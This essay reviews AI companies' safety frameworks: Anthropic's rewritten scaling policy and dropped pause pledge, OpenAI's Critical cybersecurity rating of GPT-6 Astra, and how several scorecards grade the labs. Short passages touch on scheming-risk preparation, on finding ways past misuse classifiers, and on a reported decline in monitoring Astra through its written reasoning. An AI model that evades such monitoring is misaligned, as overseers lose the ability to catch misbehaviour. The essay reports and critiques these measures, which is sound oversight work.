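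No outsider could have found this from the public report, so the review added something. But METR thought readers still had to rely on its judgement more than they should. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic also dropped an agreed check on how it divided its computing power, according to the Korean summary *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026).

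These reviews mostly assess whether a company's risk is as low as it claims. To learn whether the company carried out every procedure it promised, the public still depends largely on the company's own admissions. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had left its bioweapon classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests, switched off for contractors' conversations with its models. This lapse, far more serious than finishing a test three days late, lasted eleven months and covered 133 million exchanges. Relying on self-disclosure also makes comparisons between companies unreliable, because a company that looks for its own failures and publishes them will seem less compliant than one that keeps quiet.

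### Rewriting a promise before it binds

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by changing it. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training its first model that needed ASL-3 safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that the company had quietly backed away from that promise.

Anthropic's case rests on its October 2024 rewrite of the policy, which replaced the promise with a duty to show that such a model did not need ASL-4. In March 2025, it also set higher capability thresholds that would require more than ASL-3, and it concluded that Opus 4 did not reach them. A marked-up copy of the policy on its website showed the changes. So Anthropic probably didn't break the policy in force, but it still hadn't kept its 2023 promise to set out the ASL-4 safeguards in detail.

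That same month, Ryan Greenblatt criticized a change that was harder to defend. About a week before announcing its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by some employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. Greenblatt objected to a company weakening a standard just before it had to meet it.

Anthropic made its biggest rewrite in February 2026 with version 3.0, which changed the original commitment to pause. It separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and put the more demanding measures in the second group. Zinner quotes its explanation that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

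Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while its competitors carried on. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, later defended the changes as necessary for flexibility, in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's criticisms. Calvin objected that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also objected to a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he said was weaker and had no binding rules on internal deployment. If that is the document Anthropic offers under the law, the company could presumably depart from its main policy without breaking the law. Chris Painter of METR worried that without clear thresholds, the danger could rise gradually and never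 set off an alarm.

Kaplan's argument is serious because a pause by one company might do little except let a less careful company take the lead. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. Such a promise was valuable because it would hold even when keeping it put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic dropped it before outsiders could see whether it would.

In exchange, Anthropic began to publish regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. At least one of these goals was specific. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set out in February 2026 to build an internal method that could find as many ways past its classifiers as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding them. It reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Outsiders can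 follow this kind of progress more easily than they could interpret the old thresholds, but Anthropic doesn't have to hold back a model if it misses a goal on the roadmap.

Other companies besides Anthropic have done this. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies on safety, found that leading companies had weakened their pledges.

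### OpenAI reaches "Critical"

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that testers had found the model could discover unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and build working attacks on them. OpenAI later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating.

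It applied the 2025 version of its framework, which differs from the one Stein-Perlman quoted. The earlier threshold required a model to find and exploit flaws in all software projects, which almost no model could ever show. The 2025 version lowered the threshold to many well-defended, critical systems, making the framework stricter on this point.

The required response had also changed. Previously, OpenAI had to bring a second rating down to High. The Korean article *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델* (2026) explains that a Critical model now needed safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI had not yet written the standard for those safeguards, and had promised to halt further development until it did.

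OpenAI paused Astra about a month before the release, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026). It then limited the released version to defensive work and opened the more advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026).

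This is some of the best evidence that a safety framework can change what a company does. OpenAI gave its own model the worst rating and held it back for a while, at some commercial cost. But it also wrote the missing standard and decided that the model had met it. Outsiders did some of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming. InfoQ notes that the card also reports a substantial decline in how well people can monitor Astra by reading its written reasoning, which is worrying for a model this capable because it makes misbehavior harder to catch.

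### Anthropic meets its threshold for AI research

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not claim to have observed the acceleration in current models. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about the direction of the company's research.

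Anthropic revised this threshold after February 2026, a change covered in its *Risk Report* (2026). The threshold still requires the pace of progress to double and still counts expected progress, but the baseline is no longer the world's leading models between 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic now compares its own pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it made before AI was contributing much. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the speed-up, so doubling the pace by buying more chips would not meet the new threshold. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to further speed-up.

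METR's figures are close to the threshold. On Anthropic's internal index of model ability, the yearly gain rose from 15 points to 29 after October 2025, which is 1.9 times as fast (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). Cotra (2026) concluded from the public evidence in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Anthropic also admitted in its filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. That admission matters more than whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2.1, because a threshold is supposed to give a company time to prepare.

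The required response has changed even more. In 2025, Anthropic's policy called for at least ASL-4 security at this point. Under the 2026 policy, as Zinner describes it, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by staff and models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests, and risk reports with outside review. None of these plans requires Anthropic to stop or slow down. In the filing, it said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

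Anthropic has taken one step that Stein-Perlman and METR were asking for in 2024. Its chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. He wants the law to require them, along with audits and limits on how fast AI may be used to build better AI. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

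## How do the post's verdicts relate to AI Lab Watch's scores?

Stein-Perlman built two scorecards for AI Lab Watch, one in spring 2024 and a replacement in May 2025. The post came out between them, in November 2024, and neither scorecard is a numerical version of the post's verdicts.

### The first scorecard

In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), Stein-Perlman said he had collected actions that leading AI companies could take to improve safety and scored some of the companies on them. The project had no funding or organisation behind it, though Michael Keenan did most of the web development. Stein-Perlman had originally wanted public attention, but some weeks before the launch he realised he was not on track to get it. He launched largely to find out whether the project was worth continuing.

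When readers urged Stein-Perlman to promote AI Lab Watch, he replied that a scorecard designed to get attention would focus less on existential risk, have a credible organisation behind it, and be scored by recognised experts. He expected someone else to make one soon.

His categories included deployment, risk assessment, training, security, internal governance and alignment research. Companies earned some of their points for promises. One criterion was a commitment to assess risks before deployment. Another was to keep the weights of the most powerful models private, or at least to name a test result that would make the company stop releasing weights. Such a result is roughly a capability threshold, so a company could earn credit for the kind of rule that belongs in a safety framework.

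Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, criticised the scorecard on LessWrong. He thought it gave too many points for voluntary promises, which companies can easily break. He also thought it was presented as covering extreme risks but was mostly about AI escaping human control, with too little on biological weapons. He thought the security scores ranked companies in the wrong order, because large technology companies had far more experience protecting their systems than startups like Anthropic and OpenAI. He noted that companies got no credit for having a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee. Overall, he found the scorecard too quirky to put social pressure on anyone.

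Anthropic's later retreat from its commitment to pause suggests that Hendrycks was right to be suspicious of promises, but he wasn't consistent. He was surprised that Microsoft had only 1 per cent for risk assessment, because it had signed the White House's voluntary commitments and he reasoned that it must be doing the checks. If promises are easy to break, Microsoft's signature is weak evidence that it was doing them.

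Stein-Perlman thanked him for the feedback and said he had some factual disagreements, which he might add later. He largely conceded the point about security. When a reader on the EA Forum said that Google's security was better than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, Stein-Perlman said he had the same impression, but that the difference was hard to capture with objective criteria and public information. A company with excellent but unpublicised security could therefore get a bad score.

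Another commenter raised a problem that also affects any attempt to grade a safety framework. The deployment criteria rewarded companies for measures already in place, such as checking customers' identities. A company whose models were not yet dangerous might sensibly wait to adopt them, but it would lose points for waiting. Stein-Perlman agreed and suggested also giving credit to a company that could show it was ready to introduce a measure and had set a low enough threshold for doing so. The commenter then noted that companies could earn points this way just by saying they would do something. For security, the commenter would give credit only for actual protection, not for plans.

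Stein-Perlman could be strict about promises himself. A reader complained that the scorecard ignored OpenAI's pledge to give 20 per cent of its computing power to its superalignment team, which was working on how to control AI much smarter than people. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the 20 per cent applied only to computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and was to be used over four years. If OpenAI's computing power quadrupled every year, that amount would be less than 0.1 per cent of what it had in 2027.

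### The 2025 scorecard

Stein-Perlman announced a replacement on 26 May 2025 in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. He had redone the content from scratch, and Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, designed the new site. As of 13 July 2025, the three companies from the November post had these scores, shown with the weight he gave each category.

| Category | What the company should do | Weight | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI |
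|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Test for dangerous capabilities, and prepare to check how models behave when the stakes are high | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Scheming risk prevention | Prepare to catch scheming models, or to use them safely | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | Publish research on extreme risks and help outside researchers | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Misuse prevention | Prepare to stop users from causing a catastrophe | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
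| Preparation for extreme security | Prepare to protect weights and code even from the most capable attackers | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risk | Report incidents, risks and capabilities | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | Plan for dangerous capabilities arriving soon and safety being hard | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** |

Each company's total is a weighted sum. Anthropic's is 0.27 × 44 + 0.21 × 3 + 0.14 × 68 + 0.12 × 12 + 0.12 × 3 + 0.08 × 35 + 0.06 × 14, or about 27.5 per cent. AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5 per cent, xAI and Microsoft 3 per cent each, and the Chinese company DeepSeek 1 per cent.

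More than three quarters of Anthropic's points come from risk assessment and safety research. Its scores for scheming and extreme security are almost zero, as are everyone else's. DeepMind is ahead of OpenAI mainly because of its research and planning, even though OpenAI scores higher on risk assessment, misuse prevention and information sharing.

If all seven categories counted equally, the totals would be about 26, 20 and 15 per cent, and the companies would rank in the same order. The ranking depends much less on the weights than on which actions Stein-Perlman listed and how he judged each company's record on them.

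In the announcement of AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great" about the numbers and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site then had so many of them. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and conveyed a lot of real information, and that he knew of no good way to make them less prominent without losing their value. Oliver Habryka, who had done some of the design, said they helped readers find the interesting material, usually where the companies' scores varied most or were especially low or high.

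Another reader, Anders Lindström, called it silly to give a percentage based on guesswork, and asked what a score of 100, 50 or 37 per cent would mean. Nobody had answered him three months later. Anthropic earned 27 per cent of the points available for the actions on Stein-Perlman's list, which doesn't mean that it had removed 27 per cent of the risk, or that a company with 54 per cent would be twice as safe. On AI Lab Watch's front page, Stein-Perlman similarly warns that the scores and weights are "largely judgment calls" and says he endorses the words more than the numbers. A commenter on the first scorecard had also warned that a company could come first and still cause a catastrophe.

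### Scores and verdicts side by side

None of the seven categories is for safety frameworks. They cover testing, research, preparation and disclosure, though a company might use its framework to show that it is prepared for misuse or theft. Stein-Perlman doesn't mention the November post in his announcement of the new scorecard. By July 2025, both OpenAI and DeepMind had replaced the frameworks that the post describes.

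DeepMind's score and verdict seem the most clearly contradictory. In November 2024, Stein-Perlman found no plan in its framework for responding to dangerous capabilities. In July 2025, he gave it 26 per cent for planning, the highest score of any company in that category. One possible reason is a research paper in which DeepMind's safety team set out how to deal with misuse and misalignment at short notice. Stein-Perlman had read little more than its long abstract, but was "quite happy" with it. Evidently, a company's researchers can have a good plan even if its framework commits it to very little. He thought the bottleneck was whether DeepMind's leaders would accept moderately costly safety measures, and later added that he thought the same about Anthropic.

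He came closest to comparing the frameworks topic by topic in a note to his February 2025 follow-up, where he listed what he liked "briefly and without justification". He liked Anthropic's work on misuse and perhaps DeepMind's. He somewhat liked DeepMind on scheming and, more doubtfully, DeepMind and Anthropic on security. The July scores fit the last two opinions, since DeepMind leads on scheming and both companies are ahead of OpenAI on security. But DeepMind's lead on scheming is 8 per cent against 3 and 2. His written praise was for being less bad than the others, which is easy to miss without the scores.

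AI Lab Watch went quiet soon afterwards. Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, a directory entry for the site's newsletter, lists twenty issues. The latest, from September 2025, was about the companies' lobbying on regulation, which Hendrycks had wanted the first scorecard to cover. Stein-Perlman had started a second website, AI Safety Claims Analysis, on the companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. In *I made a new safety scorecard* (2025), he called it approximately the only analysis of those tests he knew of.

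### Graders of the frameworks themselves

Two months before Stein-Perlman's post, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposed grading such documents from A to F, using seven criteria and 21 indicators. It did so partly because regulators might one day have to judge whether frameworks were adequate, and would need practice.

Stein-Perlman had expected someone else to make a scorecard, and the Future of Life Institute published one in December 2024. It gathered evidence on six companies and had a panel of experts grade them. For safety frameworks, the *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) gave Anthropic a D+, DeepMind and OpenAI each a D-, and the other three companies an F. The November post gives a similar impression, with Anthropic somewhat ahead and no company doing well.

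The grades have risen since. In December 2025, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave all three companies a C+ for their frameworks. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic a B- and left the other two in the C range. But in the same report the institute criticised Anthropic's rewritten policy and found weakened pledges across the leading companies, so the rising grades are poor evidence that the promises became stronger. A panel may also give credit for a longer, more detailed document or for better reporting.

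SaferAI, the French nonprofit that had criticised Anthropic's October 2024 rewrite, rates AI companies' risk management. Its founder, Siméon Campos, said in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (2024) that he hoped the companies would adopt principles from nuclear power, biosafety and aviation. SaferAI published its second round of ratings in July 2025, the same month as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), so all three graders can be compared at almost the same time.

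| July 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch, total | 27% | 17% | 21% |
| Future of Life Institute, overall | C+ | C | C- |
| Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks | C | C | D+ |
| SaferAI, risk management | 35% | 33% | 20% |

Anthropic is first or joint first in every row, and every grader thought the general standard was low. The graders disagree about second place, with Stein-Perlman putting DeepMind ahead of OpenAI and the other two putting OpenAI ahead. He gave DeepMind a lot of credit for research, which matters little when assessing a framework or a company's risk management. On the frameworks alone, his November post is closer to the other graders' rankings, because he found even fewer commitments in DeepMind's framework than in OpenAI's.

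Small differences in criteria can change the ranking. In the Future of Life Institute's detailed score sheet *Risk Governance* (2025), Anthropic leads with 48 per cent, against 38 for OpenAI and 16 for DeepMind. Anthropic gets 75 per cent for having an executive risk officer, a criterion that Hendrycks had said was missing from the first scorecard, and the other companies get zero. But in the institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Anthropic comes last of five companies with 26 per cent, and Meta comes first with 36.

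That second result is largely due to the risk tolerance criterion, which covers how much risk a company says it is willing to accept. xAI scored 57 per cent on it and Anthropic 7 per cent, largely because xAI had attached numbers to its limits. Setting numerical limits is a real merit, but a grader who rewards it is measuring how specific a framework is rather than whether the safeguards work.

The December 2025 evaluation of twelve companies' frameworks most directly supports his complaints about accountability. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the evaluation suggested that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

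Percentages from different graders are not comparable. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies* compared companies' published policies with the UK government's list of best practices and gave Anthropic 82 per cent. The centre found Amazon's response short and lacking in detail but still gave it 58 per cent, more than twice Anthropic's total on AI Lab Watch.
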